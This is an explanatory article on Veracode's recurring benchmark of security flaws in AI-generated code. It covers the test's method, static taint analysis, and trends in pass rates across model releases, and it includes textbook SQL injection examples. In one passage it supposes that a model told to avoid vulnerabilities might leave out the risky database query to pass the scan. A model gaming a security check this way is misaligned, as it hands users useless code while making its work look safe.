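# Veracode's 2026 study of AI-generated code: near-perfect syntax, little change in security

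## What did Veracode report in summer 2026?

Veracode is a company in Burlington, Massachusetts, that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Since July 2025 it has published results from a recurring test of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Veracode gives each model a set of ordinary programming tasks without mentioning security, then checks the model's code for flaws. It calls each round of testing a snapshot.

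On 28 July 2026 Veracode released its fourth snapshot. The press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reported a syntax pass rate of about 100% and a security pass rate of 56%. The models almost always wrote code that compiles, but in 44% of tasks that code had a security flaw of the kind Veracode was looking for. Veracode's infographic, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), gives the syntax pass rate as 99.9%. The security pass rate in the first report, a year earlier, was 55%, so Veracode described progress on security as stalled.

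Veracode released the report a week before Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, and invited attendees to its booth there to discuss the findings. Press coverage continued into August but is now out of date. "Stalled" fairly describes the year from July 2025 to July 2026, but on 29 October 2026 Veracode (2026) reported a new average of 62%, the first real rise in the series.

### Vulnerabilities and how people classify them

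A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owners would never allow, such as handing over other customers' records. Unlike most bugs, vulnerabilities often don't show up in normal use, because they are triggered by unusual input, which attackers supply on purpose.

A shop's website might have a page that looks up orders by surname, and its programmer might paste whatever the visitor types straight into a database query. This works when a customer types an ordinary surname such as "Jansen". But a visitor who types a piece of the database's query language instead can change what the query does, and may get back every order in the shop. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language they use to write such queries.

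The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software flaw. SQL injection, which has appeared in thousands of unrelated programs, is CWE-89. MITRE also runs a better-known list, CVE, of individual vulnerabilities in particular products. Veracode often writes that a model's code contained a "known vulnerability", by which it means a new instance of a known type of flaw.

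Veracode tests for four entries in the catalogue:

| CWE number | Common name | What goes wrong | OWASP Top 10 category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-89 | SQL injection | User input changes the meaning of a database query | Injection |
| CWE-80 | Cross-site scripting (XSS) | User input lands in a web page, and another person's browser runs it as code | Injection |
| CWE-117 | Log injection | User input forges or corrupts entries in a program's log | Logging failures |
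| CWE-327 | Weak cryptography | The program uses an encryption or hashing algorithm that experts consider broken or risky | Cryptographic failures |

The last column refers to the Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP publishes this ranking of the most serious categories of risk in web applications every few years. Most of the categories cover many CWE numbers.

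The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* describe the 44% as the share of tasks in which models introduced an OWASP Top 10 vulnerability. That is correct, since all four of Veracode's flaw types fall under the list, but it is easy to misread as meaning that Veracode checked for everything on it. None of Veracode's tasks tests for broken access control, the top category in OWASP's ranking, which can, for example, let a customer change a number in a web address and see someone else's account. Code that passes is free of the flaw its task tests for, as far as the scanner can tell, but it could still have others.

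The scanner uses static analysis, which looks for flaws in code without running it. (The industry calls this SAST, for static application security testing.) A static analysis tool first parses the program into a structure it can search, then applies rules to it. A simple rule might warn of weak cryptography whenever the program calls an outdated hashing algorithm such as MD5. Injection flaws take more work to find. In the surname example, the tool would follow the visitor's text from where it enters the program through each variable and function call, and raise a warning if the text reached the database query without first going through a step that makes it safe. Specialists call this step sanitisation, and they call the text tainted until it has been sanitised.

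The alternative to static analysis is dynamic testing, in which a tester runs the program and attacks it. Static analysis is better suited to a large comparison of models because nobody has to build a working application around each answer, and the same rules apply to every model. Because it relies on rules, it sometimes flags harmless code or misses real flaws. Veracode used its own scanner, which it also sells.

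### What the two pass rates measure

The syntax pass rate is the share of a model's answers that compile or parse. Compiling translates code into a form that a computer can execute, and it fails if the code breaks the language's rules, for example through a missing bracket or a misspelled variable name. Python and JavaScript usually have no separate compiling step, so the comparable test is whether the code parses, meaning whether it is grammatical.

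The security pass rate is the share of a model's answers in which Veracode's scanner does not find the flaw that Veracode built the task to test. The 44% is the remaining share, in which the scanner does find the flaw.

The benchmark described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) has 80 tasks, in each of which the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. A score of 56% means about 45 safe answers out of 80. The best model in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68%, or about 54 safe answers, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max, scored 50%, or 40. The rise from 55% to 56% since the first report is less than one task, so Veracode's description, "virtually unchanged", seems right. Eleven models with 80 answers each would produce 880 answers. With a syntax pass rate of 99.9%, about one of those would fail to compile, while nearly 390 would contain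 the security flaw.

Many accounts of the study, including Veracode's own, go further and say that the code works. In the blog post introducing the findings, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode warns about insecure code that "compiles, runs, and looks clean". eSecurity Planet writes of code that "compiles and operates as expected". In its press release for the first report, Veracode (2025) described AI as producing "functional code".

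The study doesn't show whether the code does what the comment asked for. In the method Veracode describes in its spring update, the model writes the function and the scanner examines it, but no one runs the function to compare its output with the request. Apart from security, the only quality check is whether the code compiles.

A model could answer the surname search task in several ways. It could build the query by pasting in the visitor's text, which compiles and works but fails the security check. It could use the standard safe method of passing the text to the database separately from the query, which compiles, works and passes. It could also use the safe method but search the wrong column. That function would be useless but would still compile and pass the security check, as would one that ignores the request and returns an empty list.

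It is hard to tell from Veracode's figures alone how much this matters in practice. Most of the answers probably do work, since the tasks are short and current models are very good at short functions. But that is an inference from other evidence about the models, and the headline contrast in the July report is between syntax and security. Several other research groups do run the code, and count an answer as a success only if it works and lacks the flaw.

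The security result is also limited because Veracode tested the models alone, without the self-testing agents, automatic scanners and human reviewers that software companies often use with them. The Next Web noted that these add a layer of defence in real use. The 44% therefore measures how often models generate flaws, not how often those flaws reach the software people use. Veracode tends to present its failure rate alongside the statement that AI now writes roughly half of all committed code (code saved to a project's shared record). That statement is unqualified in the press release, but in the blog post it applies only to organisations that have adopted AI coding tools.

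### How many models Veracode counted

Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks for the July report, according to the full report's download page, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The press release's "more than 100 models" is the total since testing began, though some readers will have taken it as the number tested for July.

Veracode's running total of models is a little odd. Its first report, in July 2025, already covered more than 100 models, and its spring 2026 update put the total at "over 150", but in July 2026 the company again said "more than 100". The figures don't strictly contradict each other, since 161 is also more than 100, but the headlines used the vaguer one.

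| Snapshot | Models, in Veracode's description | Security pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | More than 100 | 55% on average |
| October 2025 | The latest releases | About 50–59% for most new models from companies other than OpenAI |
| Spring 2026 | The latest flagship models; over 150 tested to date | 55% on average |
| July 2026 | 11 new models; more than 100 tracked in all | 56% on average |
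| October 2026 | 18 | 62% on average |

The October 2025 row comes from Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025). The count of 18 models comes from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a software blogger's close reading of the latest results.

The time span is also unclear. On the download page Veracode writes that it tested the models "over four years", although it published its first results only in July 2025. SamHouston (2026), in *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, a post on Veracode's community site, dates the flat trend back to 2023. These dates most likely refer to when the models were released. Veracode's first report plotted scores against each model's release date, and the oldest models on that chart go back to 2023. By July 2026, then, Veracode's series of tests covered one year but included models released over several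 years.

It is also unclear which models the 56% average covers. Veracode's press release gives it as the average across all four snapshots and more than 100 models, but other figures in the release don't fit that. Veracode reports an average of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. If every model belongs to one group or the other, the overall average must lie between those two figures. An average of only the 11 new models fits much better. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, the next two models about 62%, and six more between 50% and 53%. Whatever the remaining two scored, the average for the 11 is between 54% and 58%.

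So the 56% most likely describes the 11 newest models, unless Veracode weights its averages in a way it has not explained. If it does describe those 11, the 55% from a year earlier comes from a very different group of more than 100 models, including much older ones. That makes the small difference between the two figures more surprising, since one would expect new models to do better than a group that includes models from 2023.

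These results leave open whether some kinds of model write safer code than others, and why models reliably avoid certain flaws but introduce others most of the time. It is also unclear how much can be concluded from one company's scanner run on 80 short tasks, whether researchers using other methods see the same gap, and what would close it if they do.

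## How does the test decide whether code is secure?

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes the method most fully. The 80 tasks cover the four types of flaw in four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), with five tasks for each combination. Each language and each flaw has 20 tasks, so one task is worth 1.25 percentage points of a model's overall score but 5 points of its score for one language. Veracode used the same 80-task design through July 2026. The October 2026 round had the same languages and flaw types, but Vonk found no count of tasks per language or flaw in the blog post or press release.

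Veracode made each task by removing part of a function's body and leaving a comment in its place. The model gets only this code and an instruction to fill in the gap, which can always be done securely or insecurely. The five functions for each combination differ in structure and naming, partly to avoid strong hints such as a variable called `untrusted_text`.

Veracode then compiles the completed function, if the language requires it, and sends it to the scanner. If an answer doesn't compile, Veracode counts it in the syntax results but doesn't scan it. The report doesn't specify whether such an answer also counts as a security failure, but Veracode most likely excludes it from the security pass rate. According to Veracode's spring 2026 update, syntax pass rates were only about 50% in 2023, while security pass rates have stayed between 45% and 55% since then. If code that didn't compile counted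 as insecure, almost all the early models' code that did compile must have been secure, which is hard to believe.

Excluding code that doesn't compile makes little difference to current scores, since nearly all answers now compile, but it makes comparisons with 2023 slightly less reliable. An early model whose code compiled in 40 tasks and was safe in 20 of them would score 50%, the same as a current model with 40 safe answers out of 80. The early model's score would also leave out the tasks where it had the most trouble producing code that compiled.

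### Worked example: fetching a user by ID

Veracode's report shows one task, a Python function called `get_user_data`. The function takes a user ID, connects to a database, runs a query and returns the results, but the query is missing. A comment in its place says to select all columns of the `users` table where the ID matches. The code below the function reads an ID typed by the user, passes it to the function and prints the result.

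A model could fill the gap by joining the ID onto the text of the query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
```

If someone enters `7`, the database receives `SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 7` and returns that user's row. If someone enters `1 OR 1=1`, the database receives this instead:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 1 OR 1=1
```

The database returns every row for which the condition after `WHERE` is true. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the program prints the whole table.

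The secure way to fill the gap is a parameterised query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the ID. The program passes the query and the ID to the database separately, so the database fixes the query's structure before it fills in the ID. Entering `7` returns the same row as before. If someone enters `1 OR 1=1`, the database looks for a user whose ID is that entire text and finds none, so the program prints an empty list.

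Both versions return the same results for ordinary IDs, so a programmer who tried the function a few times wouldn't notice a difference. Some insecure versions would even withstand the attack above. If the model had put quotation marks around the ID inside the query text, the database would treat `1 OR 1=1` as harmless text. But an attacker could close the quotation early by entering `1' OR '1'='1`, and would again get the whole table. Static analysis doesn't depend on someone guessing the right attack. It flags both insecure versions because the user's text ends up inside the query.

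### Following tainted data through a program

Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), the press release for the first report, identifies the scanner as Veracode Static Analysis. Since this is a commercial product, its documentation and support forum give a fairly good idea of what code passes.

To find an injection flaw, a scanner must identify where outside data enters a program (the source) and where that data could do harm (the sink). Veracode's *About supported cleansing functions* lists user input, files, databases, web services and other applications as untrusted sources. In the example, the source is the line that reads the ID from the keyboard, and the sink is the query text in the call to `cursor.execute`.

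The scanner builds a model of how data can move through the program. As the software company Qt explains in its introduction to taint analysis, this turns the search for flaws into a question about a graph, namely whether any route leads from a source to a sink. In the insecure version, there is such a route:

1. The program reads text from the keyboard and stores it in `user_id`. The text is tainted.
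2. The program passes `user_id` to `get_user_data`, so the function's parameter is tainted too.
3. The function joins the parameter to a fixed piece of text. The result is tainted because part of it is.
4. The function passes the result to `cursor.execute` as the query, and the scanner reports SQL injection.

The secure version also passes the ID to `cursor.execute`, but only as a separate value. The query text is a fixed string that outside data can't change, so the scanner reports nothing.

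On its support forum, Veracode advises customers against testing the scanner by planting flaws in their own code, because many such flaws take no data from outside the application and so pose no real risk. The injection tasks therefore presumably all need a source of outside data somewhere in the code. In the printed example, that source is the keyboard line, and a model could work out from the last few lines which variables hold user data. But Veracode's report later says that models can't do this because the tasks have no context beyond the individual functions. Only one task is in print, so it's hard to say how typical the example is.

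### What counts as making data safe

A route from a source to a sink isn't a flaw if the program sanitises the data on the way. Veracode keeps lists of functions that its scanner accepts as sanitisation. For cross-site scripting, its *Supported Python cleansing functions* includes `html.escape()`, which converts the `<` that begins an HTML tag into a code that browsers display as an ordinary character. For log injection, it lists only `encode()`, `anticrlf()` and `repr()`. `repr()` turns a line break into the visible characters `\n`, so a user can't start a new line that looks like a separate log entry.

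The lists differ by language. Veracode's *Supported JavaScript cleansing functions* lists `encodeURIComponent` for both flaws but `JSON.stringify` only for log injection. The scanner also recognises some safe techniques that don't use a listed function, such as setting an element's `textContent`, which makes the browser show the user's text without reading it as HTML. It accepts the library function `DOMPurify.sanitize` only with its default settings, because a developer could change them in ways that let dangerous code through.

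A Veracode employee explained on the company's forum that the scanner drops a cross-site scripting warning only if every flow of data into the dangerous statement passes through an accepted function. A customer had asked why the scanner still reported pages that called accepted functions through a wrapper, a function the customer had written. The employee replied that a wrapper makes the program more complicated, so the scanner is likely to find flows that bypass the sanitisation, for instance when an error occurs partway. The employee recommended calling the accepted function as close to the dangerous statement as possible.

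A model could lose points for safe code. Veracode's *About custom cleansers* warns that the scanner may not recognise sanitising functions that organisations write themselves. If a model removed line breaks from a username with Python's `replace()`, the log entry would be safe, but the scanner might still count the answer as a failure because `replace()` isn't on the list. The scanner could also pass unsafe code. Another forum user, DJ, pointed out that a function on the .NET list (which covers C#) was supposed to prevent log injection but left line breaks in place. Veracode agreed and changed the scanner.

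The scanner can find weak cryptography from the choice of algorithm alone, without tracing tainted data. So only 60 of Veracode's 80 tasks depend on that tracing. SonarSource's *Security-related rules*, the documentation for a competing scanner, likewise separates injection rules from configuration rules, which look for a bad setting.

### What the scanner ignores

Veracode describes its engine as precise and interprocedural, but not flow-sensitive or path-sensitive. These are standard terms for how much of a program's behaviour an analysis takes into account.

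An interprocedural analysis follows data from one function into another. This is necessary in the example because the program reads the ID outside `get_user_data` and uses it inside. Analyzing one function at a time would not show where the ID came from, so the tool would have to flag every parameter of unknown origin or ignore them all.

A flow-sensitive analysis takes account of the order in which statements run. Consider these three lines:

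```python
name = input("Name: ")
name = "guest"
log.info("Login by " + name)
```

This is safe because the second line replaces whatever the user typed. A flow-sensitive analysis would detect the replacement. A flow-insensitive one, in its simplest form, combines every value the program ever stores in `name`, so it treats the variable as tainted throughout and raises a false alarm.

Taken literally, this would be a serious problem for the test. A natural way to sanitise a value is `name = repr(name)`, and an analysis that ignored order entirely would still treat `name` as containing the original text. Many flow-insensitive tools avoid most of the problem by giving a variable a new internal name each time the program assigns to it. Veracode doesn't say whether its engine does this, but a commercial scanner probably handles such a common pattern correctly.

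A path-sensitive analysis tracks which branches a program can take and under what conditions. Veracode's *Using an Allow-list in a Way Static Analysis can Detect* shows what happens without it. The example is a Java program that opens one of three images using a filename supplied by a visitor. The first version stops with an error if the name isn't one of the three permitted ones, and otherwise opens the file using the visitor's input. Veracode acknowledges that this prevents an attacker from opening other files, but its scanner can't detect this. The second version makes the same check, but opens the file using the matching name from the program's own code. This has the same effect, and the scanner accepts it because it can trace the filename to a fixed value in the program.

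The difference is that the scanner looks at where a value came from, and not at which tests the value had to pass on the way. In the first version the filename still comes from the visitor. A model could run into the same problem in the user ID task if it wrote this:

```python
if not user_id.isdigit():
    raise ValueError("Invalid ID")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
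```

The check rejects `1 OR 1=1` because it contains characters other than digits. Most security specialists would still prefer the parameterised query, because a later programmer might remove the check, but the code as written isn't open to the attack. The scanner would probably flag it anyway. Veracode explains in a forum answer about database code that the scanner closes the warning if it can determine that a query consists only of fixed parts, but doesn't automatically verify checks on the user's input. A customer can document such a check and ask their security team to accept it. The benchmark has no equivalent step, so code that relied on such a check would most likely fail.

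Leaving out paths makes sense because their number grows very quickly. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches, one after another, has over a million possible paths, and real applications have far more branches. Path-insensitive tools merge the results wherever branches meet again. Abhik Roychoudhury, of the National University of Singapore, notes in lecture slides that this makes the output approximate and produces many false alarms. More sensitivity would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. As Qt points out, no method can decide for every possible program whether sensitive data will reach a sink, so some false alarms and missed flaws are unavoidable.

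### Why these four flaws?

Veracode gives three reasons for choosing these four flaws. They all belong to important categories in the OWASP Top 10. For each flaw, a plain description of what the code should do allows both a secure and an insecure solution. Veracode also considers its scanner very accurate for these flaws, so it doesn't review the results by hand. It gives no error rate to support its claim of accuracy.

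The second reason rules out path manipulation (CWE-73), the flaw in the image example. If a program opens whatever filename a visitor supplies, the visitor can enter something like `../../../etc/passwd` to get out of the images folder and read a system file. To prevent this, a programmer has to know which files visitors may open, which depends on the application. A model could write a generic check, but it can't reliably fill in the right folder unless someone specifies it. Veracode's own product has the same requirement. According to Veracode's *Supported Java cleansing functions*, the scanner accepts code that makes a file path safe by comparing it with an allowed base directory.

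This is a sensible criterion, but the four flaws don't meet it equally well. Veracode notes that a strong encryption algorithm is always the right choice, and so is a parameterised query, whether or not the ID comes from a user. For the other two flaws, cross-site scripting and log injection, the right choice depends on which variables hold user data, and Veracode says its tasks don't give the model that information.

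Still, a cautious programmer who didn't know where a piece of text came from could sanitise it. This usually does little harm in a log, but it can go wrong in a web page, where text meant to contain formatting would appear with its HTML tags visible. Sanitising is at least a safe default, whereas a programmer who doesn't know the permitted folder can't guess it. That seems enough to justify leaving out path manipulation while keeping the log and web page tasks, though an insecure answer to one of those is weaker evidence of carelessness than a query pasted together from user input.

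Veracode chose the flaws in its test partly because its scanner finds them reliably. That left out flaws that static analysis is bad at finding, so the test can't show whether models do better or worse on those.

### Why does the prompt say nothing about security?

Veracode wanted to see what a model chooses when nothing pushes it toward secure or insecure code. It argues that surrounding code would influence the choice, since a model that sees existing database queries will probably write its own in the same style. This would make the model's code more secure in a carefully written project and less secure in a careless one, so a score from a test with surrounding code would partly reflect the project Veracode had picked.

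The company also argues that there are too many possible prompts to test, and that small changes in wording can lead to very different answers. It expects most programmers to focus on what the code should do, often without realising that a request has security implications. For example, a programmer who doesn't know about log injection won't ask a model to prevent it.

Veracode accepts that models might choose the secure option more often if the prompt asked for it, but the study doesn't measure this effect. Veracode doubts that asking would be enough to prevent flaws that depend on sanitisation, because the model would still have to work out which variables are tainted. In a large application, that can mean following data through many functions and files.

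These are good reasons for a test that compares models, but they are less convincing if the aim is to predict what programmers get in daily use. Veracode mentions that coding assistants often add a standing set of instructions (a system prompt) to every request. Assistants can also usually read other files in the project, and agents can run tests or a scanner and then revise their code. Veracode tested the models without any of this. The bare prompt is closest to what happens when someone pastes a function into a chatbot and copies the answer back without further checks.

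### Could a model pass by writing code that does nothing?

Because no one runs the code, a function that never queries the database would pass the user ID task. Veracode lists the lack of a functional check as a threat to the validity of its study. It says it omitted the check because many other studies already measure whether models write working code, and because automatic checks are hard to design for code that depends on outside systems such as databases.

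The second reason is only partly convincing. For the user ID task, a tester could create a small database with three users, request the second one and check whether the function returns the right row. The tester could then enter `1 OR 1=1` to see whether the function returns all three. Building similar tests for 80 tasks in four languages would be a fair amount of work, particularly for web pages and logs, but Veracode would only have to do it once, and it has used the tasks for several rounds.

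If a function is both incorrect and insecure, Veracode still counts the result as useful, because a model that pastes user input into the wrong query has made the same security mistake. Incorrect code that passes the security test could distort the results, but Veracode's researchers manually checked a small subset of the answers and found such cases "extremely rare", with no material effect.

Veracode doesn't say how many answers it read or how it chose them, so the check can't support a precise estimate. But the conclusion is plausible, because the comment asks for a query and the prompt doesn't mention security, so a model has little reason to skip the query. Models might skip it more often if they were told to avoid vulnerabilities, since leaving out the risky step would be an easy way to comply. Answers that skip the query would also make the models look safer than they are, so they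 can't explain the low security pass rate.

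## Do newer, larger or reasoning models write safer code?

Veracode has published five rounds of results from broadly the same test, so its scores roughly show whether models have started to write safer code by default. The average score barely improved until October 2026. Some companies' models had improved a lot by then, but this is hard to see in the averages because Veracode tests a different set of models each time.

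| Snapshot | Average | Highest score | Models in the snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 55% | No leader named | More than 100 |
| October 2025 | 56.6% (calculated from the 20 published scores) | GPT-5 Mini, 72% | 20 |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | No leader named | Not stated |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% | 11 |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% | 18 |

The first report did not name a leader because Veracode chose not to sort its results by company. In October 2025 Veracode listed scores for 20 recent models but gave no overall average. The simple average of those scores is 56.6%, so the first four averages are within two points of each other.

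Ten of the 20 models on the list came from OpenAI and averaged 61.0%, while the ten from other companies averaged 52.2%. Most of OpenAI's lead came from five reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. OpenAI released these five in August 2025, and they averaged about 66%, compared with 53.5% for the other 15 models on the list.

In July 2025 Veracode called security performance "remarkably consistent across models". That was no longer true three months later, when scores ranged from 49% to 72%. By October 2026, according to Vonk, they ranged from 44% to 73%.

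### Which companies' models improved?

eSecurity Planet described the security of AI-generated code as "largely stagnant" in August 2026, but that fits some companies much better than others.

Anthropic's Claude models showed little change in security until mid-2026, then improved quickly. In Veracode's October 2025 update, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 both scored 51%, Sonnet 4 53%, Opus 4 50%, Opus 4.1 49% and Sonnet 4.5 50%. Veracode saw a small dip in the latest releases, but only a few tasks separate the best of these six models from the worst. In spring 2026 Veracode still found no improvement in Claude 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.8 then scored 62% on the July leaderboard, as eSecurity Planet reported, and Opus 5.5 reached 73% in October. The failure rate fell by almost half in about a year, from 51% for Opus 4.1 to 27% for Opus 5.5.

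OpenAI's models improved earlier. GPT-4.1 and o4 Mini, both from April 2025, scored 59%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, released that August, scored 70% and 72%. In the later rounds for which Veracode named a leader, OpenAI's best scores were 68% in July 2026 and 73% in October, so its models have improved little since GPT-5.

The spring 2026 results for OpenAI are puzzling. Veracode reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were within the margin of error of GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 still scored about 59%, they had lost most of what GPT-5 gained. But in the same update, Veracode described OpenAI's reasoning models as an exception to the flat trend and cited the GPT-5 series' scores of 70–72%. Veracode may have run GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with little or no reasoning, which could explain the discrepancy. Veracode didn't give the settings, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's models wrote less secure code for a few months.

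Between the July and October snapshots, Veracode also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports an overall score of 70%, against 68% for GPT-5.5. The Python score rose from 70% to 85%, or three more safe answers out of 20 tasks. There were only about two more safe answers overall, and JavaScript didn't change, so Java and C# together must have lost about one. Veracode concluded that a team writing Python and a team writing Java could have very different experiences of the same upgrade. That seems right as a general warning, though three tasks aren't much evidence that this model is especially strong in Python.

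The other companies' results are less complete, but what there is looks flat:

| Company | Best score in October 2025 | Later score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, 53% | Claude Opus 5.5, 73% (October 2026) | +20 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini, 72% | GPT-6-Sol, 73% (October 2026) | +1 point |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59% | Gemini 3, 55–60% (spring 2026) | Little or none |
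| Alibaba | Qwen3 Coder, 50% | Qwen3.7-max, 50% (July 2026) | None |

Veracode found a small improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, but Gemini 3 was still within the range where most models had been for years. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last in the July 2026 round, with the same score as the company's coding models a year earlier. Veracode reported that models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, did better than several Western models in the same round.

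Models as a group can improve little on this test while individual companies' models improve a lot. A newer model may be better at programming without writing safer code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar contrast from a study by Ilya Kabanov, in which the newest models solved 83–95% of tasks but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and lacked the tested flaw.

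### Was 73% a record?

In its October 2026 press release, Veracode described 73% as a record that broke "the previous high of 68%", but 68% was only the best score in July 2026. GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier, and Veracode had announced that score in a press release as the highest recorded to date.

In its July infographic, Veracode still cited the earlier record, writing "Even the best got worse: last year's leader was 72%". The October press release therefore presents a one-point rise over that record as a five-point rise.

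Even the one-point difference may come from rounding. If the scanner examined 80 answers from each model, 58 safe answers would be 72.5%, which some software rounds to 72% and some to 73%. No other number of safe answers fits either score, since 57 would round to 71% and 59 to 74%. A real difference is possible if some answers didn't compile or if Veracode changed the number of tasks in October 2026. But there is no good evidence that the best model of October 2026 wrote safer code in this test than GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released 14 months earlier.

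The claim that "even the best got worse" is also slightly odd, because it compares two different models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.5. Their scores differ by about four tasks, which could easily be chance. Neither the press release nor the infographic gives any reason to think that a particular model's code became less secure.

By October 2026, more than one company had a model that scored in the low seventies. A year earlier, the best model from any company other than OpenAI scored 59%.

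### How much of the October rise is real?

The average score rose from 56% in July to 62% in October. Vonk checked the October figure and found that the 18 leaderboard scores average 62.1%. But the July figure most likely covers 11 models, and Vonk points out that part of the increase may come from newer, stronger models joining the list.

Veracode's average can rise because newer, safer models join the list, which is the progress that matters to someone choosing a model today. It can also rise because Veracode tests more models from companies that were already doing well, or drops some weak ones. In that case, a user who moves from one company's old model to its new one may see no benefit.

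The two model upgrades with known scores account for only a small part of the rise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 points more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6-Sol scored 5 points more than GPT-5.5. If Veracode had replaced only the two older models and kept the other nine from July, the average would have risen by about 1.5 points. The remaining 4.5 points must come from improvements at other companies, further models by the same two companies, or a different selection of models.

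Veracode must have dropped some of the July models from its October list as well as adding new ones, unless the July models' scores changed a lot when it tested them again. If all 11 July models had stayed with the same scores, they would contribute about 616 of the 1,118 points on the October leaderboard, leaving 502 for seven new models. One of the new models must have scored 44%, since no July model scored below 50%. The other six would then need to average about 76%, which is higher than the top score.

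Dropping models from the test can change the average a lot, even if no model improves. Six of the 11 models in July scored between 50% and 53%, and without them the July average would have been about 61%. The average also depends on the mix of companies. In the October 2025 list, where half the models came from OpenAI, changing OpenAI's share from a quarter to three quarters would raise the average from about 54% to 59%.

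Selection may not explain the whole rise. The October list still includes weak models that score between 44% and 50%, so for the average to be 62%, the models above them must average at least 64%. In July, only GPT-5.5 was clearly above 62%. High scores had therefore become much more common among the models Veracode tested, even though the top score hardly moved. The newest models from at least some companies seem safer than their predecessors, but six points isn't a reliable estimate of the improvement.

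Vonk also noticed that the October breakdowns don't match the headline figure. The average over the four types of flaw is 50.4%, and the average over the four languages is 52.9%. If each flaw and each language has the same number of tasks, both should be close to 62%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the categories differently.

It seems more likely that the breakdowns cover every model Veracode has tested, while the headline covers only the latest ones. That would explain why the breakdowns barely change between rounds, since a few new models hardly move an average over so many. The figures also fit fairly well. By Veracode's running total, the number of models should have risen from about 162 before October to 180 after it. The average over the four flaw types was 49.25% in July. To raise it to 50.4%, the 18 additional models would have to average about 61%, almost the same as the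 published 62%. Rounding in the July figures could shift that estimate by about five points in either direction, so the close match is partly luck.

Pooling with earlier rounds can't explain the gap in the first report, which had no earlier rounds. Veracode's overall average there was also 55%, but its averages by model size were all about 51%, so something else must also contribute to the difference. Still, it makes sense to treat Veracode's comparisons by size, specialisation and reasoning as averages over many models from several years, rather than as results for the latest ones.

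### Are larger models safer?

Veracode sorts models by their number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns during training, into small (under 20 billion), medium (20 to 100 billion) and large (over 100 billion). In its July 2025 report, all three groups averaged between 50.6% and 51.1%. In July 2026, large models averaged 53.3%, medium 51.3% and small 51.1%, and Veracode concluded that size had "essentially no effect". By October, according to Vonk, large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%, and Veracode accepted for the first time that larger models did better.

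The advantage of large models grew from almost nothing to about four points in 15 months. If these averages include older models, the latest large models must be well ahead of the latest small ones, because the many older models shrink the average difference.

Size may not be the cause. Large models also tend to come from the companies with the most money for training, and those companies may do more to make the code their models write secure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't publish the sizes of their main models, and Veracode's 2025 report doesn't explain how it sorted them by size.

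Comparing models from the same family avoids some of these problems, since they usually have similar training and come out at about the same time. The October 2025 list contains six families with at least two sizes:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20b, 57% | 120b, 65% | +8 points |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nano, 65% | GPT-5, 70% | +5 points |
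| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Nano, 52% | GPT-4.1, 59% | +7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Flash, 51% | Pro, 59% | +8 points |
| Qwen3 Coder (Alibaba) | 30B, 50% | 480B, 50% | None |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Sonnet, 53% | Opus, 50% | −3 points |

The names of the gpt-oss and Qwen3 Coder models give their approximate number of parameters in billions. For the other families, the size order comes from how the companies market the models. The larger model did better in four of the six families. Across all six, its average lead was about four points, the same difference Veracode reported a year later. Six pairs are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that size may have had a modest effect all along, and that pooling models from many companies hid it.

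Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen3 Coder 480B has 16 times as many parameters as the 30B version and scored the same. GPT-5 Mini, which is between Nano and the full model in size, scored 72% and beat the full model by about two tasks. A larger model can probably learn more about what makes code secure, but it will still write the insecure version if nothing in its training made the secure version more likely.

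In October 2025, security scores also differed much more between model families than within them, so choosing the right family would have improved security far more than choosing the largest model in it. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, outscored every model on the list from another company. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored 7 points higher than a Qwen model 24 times its size.

Vonk worries that safer code now comes from the most expensive models, so customers pay for security by the token (the unit of text by which companies charge for AI). The October 2026 averages partly support this, but GPT-5 Mini is a counterexample. OpenAI sold it as a cheaper alternative to GPT-5, and it held the highest score in the series for a year.

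### Are coding models safer?

Models with extra training for programming, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder, did about as well as general-purpose models in Veracode's security tests. In July 2026 Veracode reported an average of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones.

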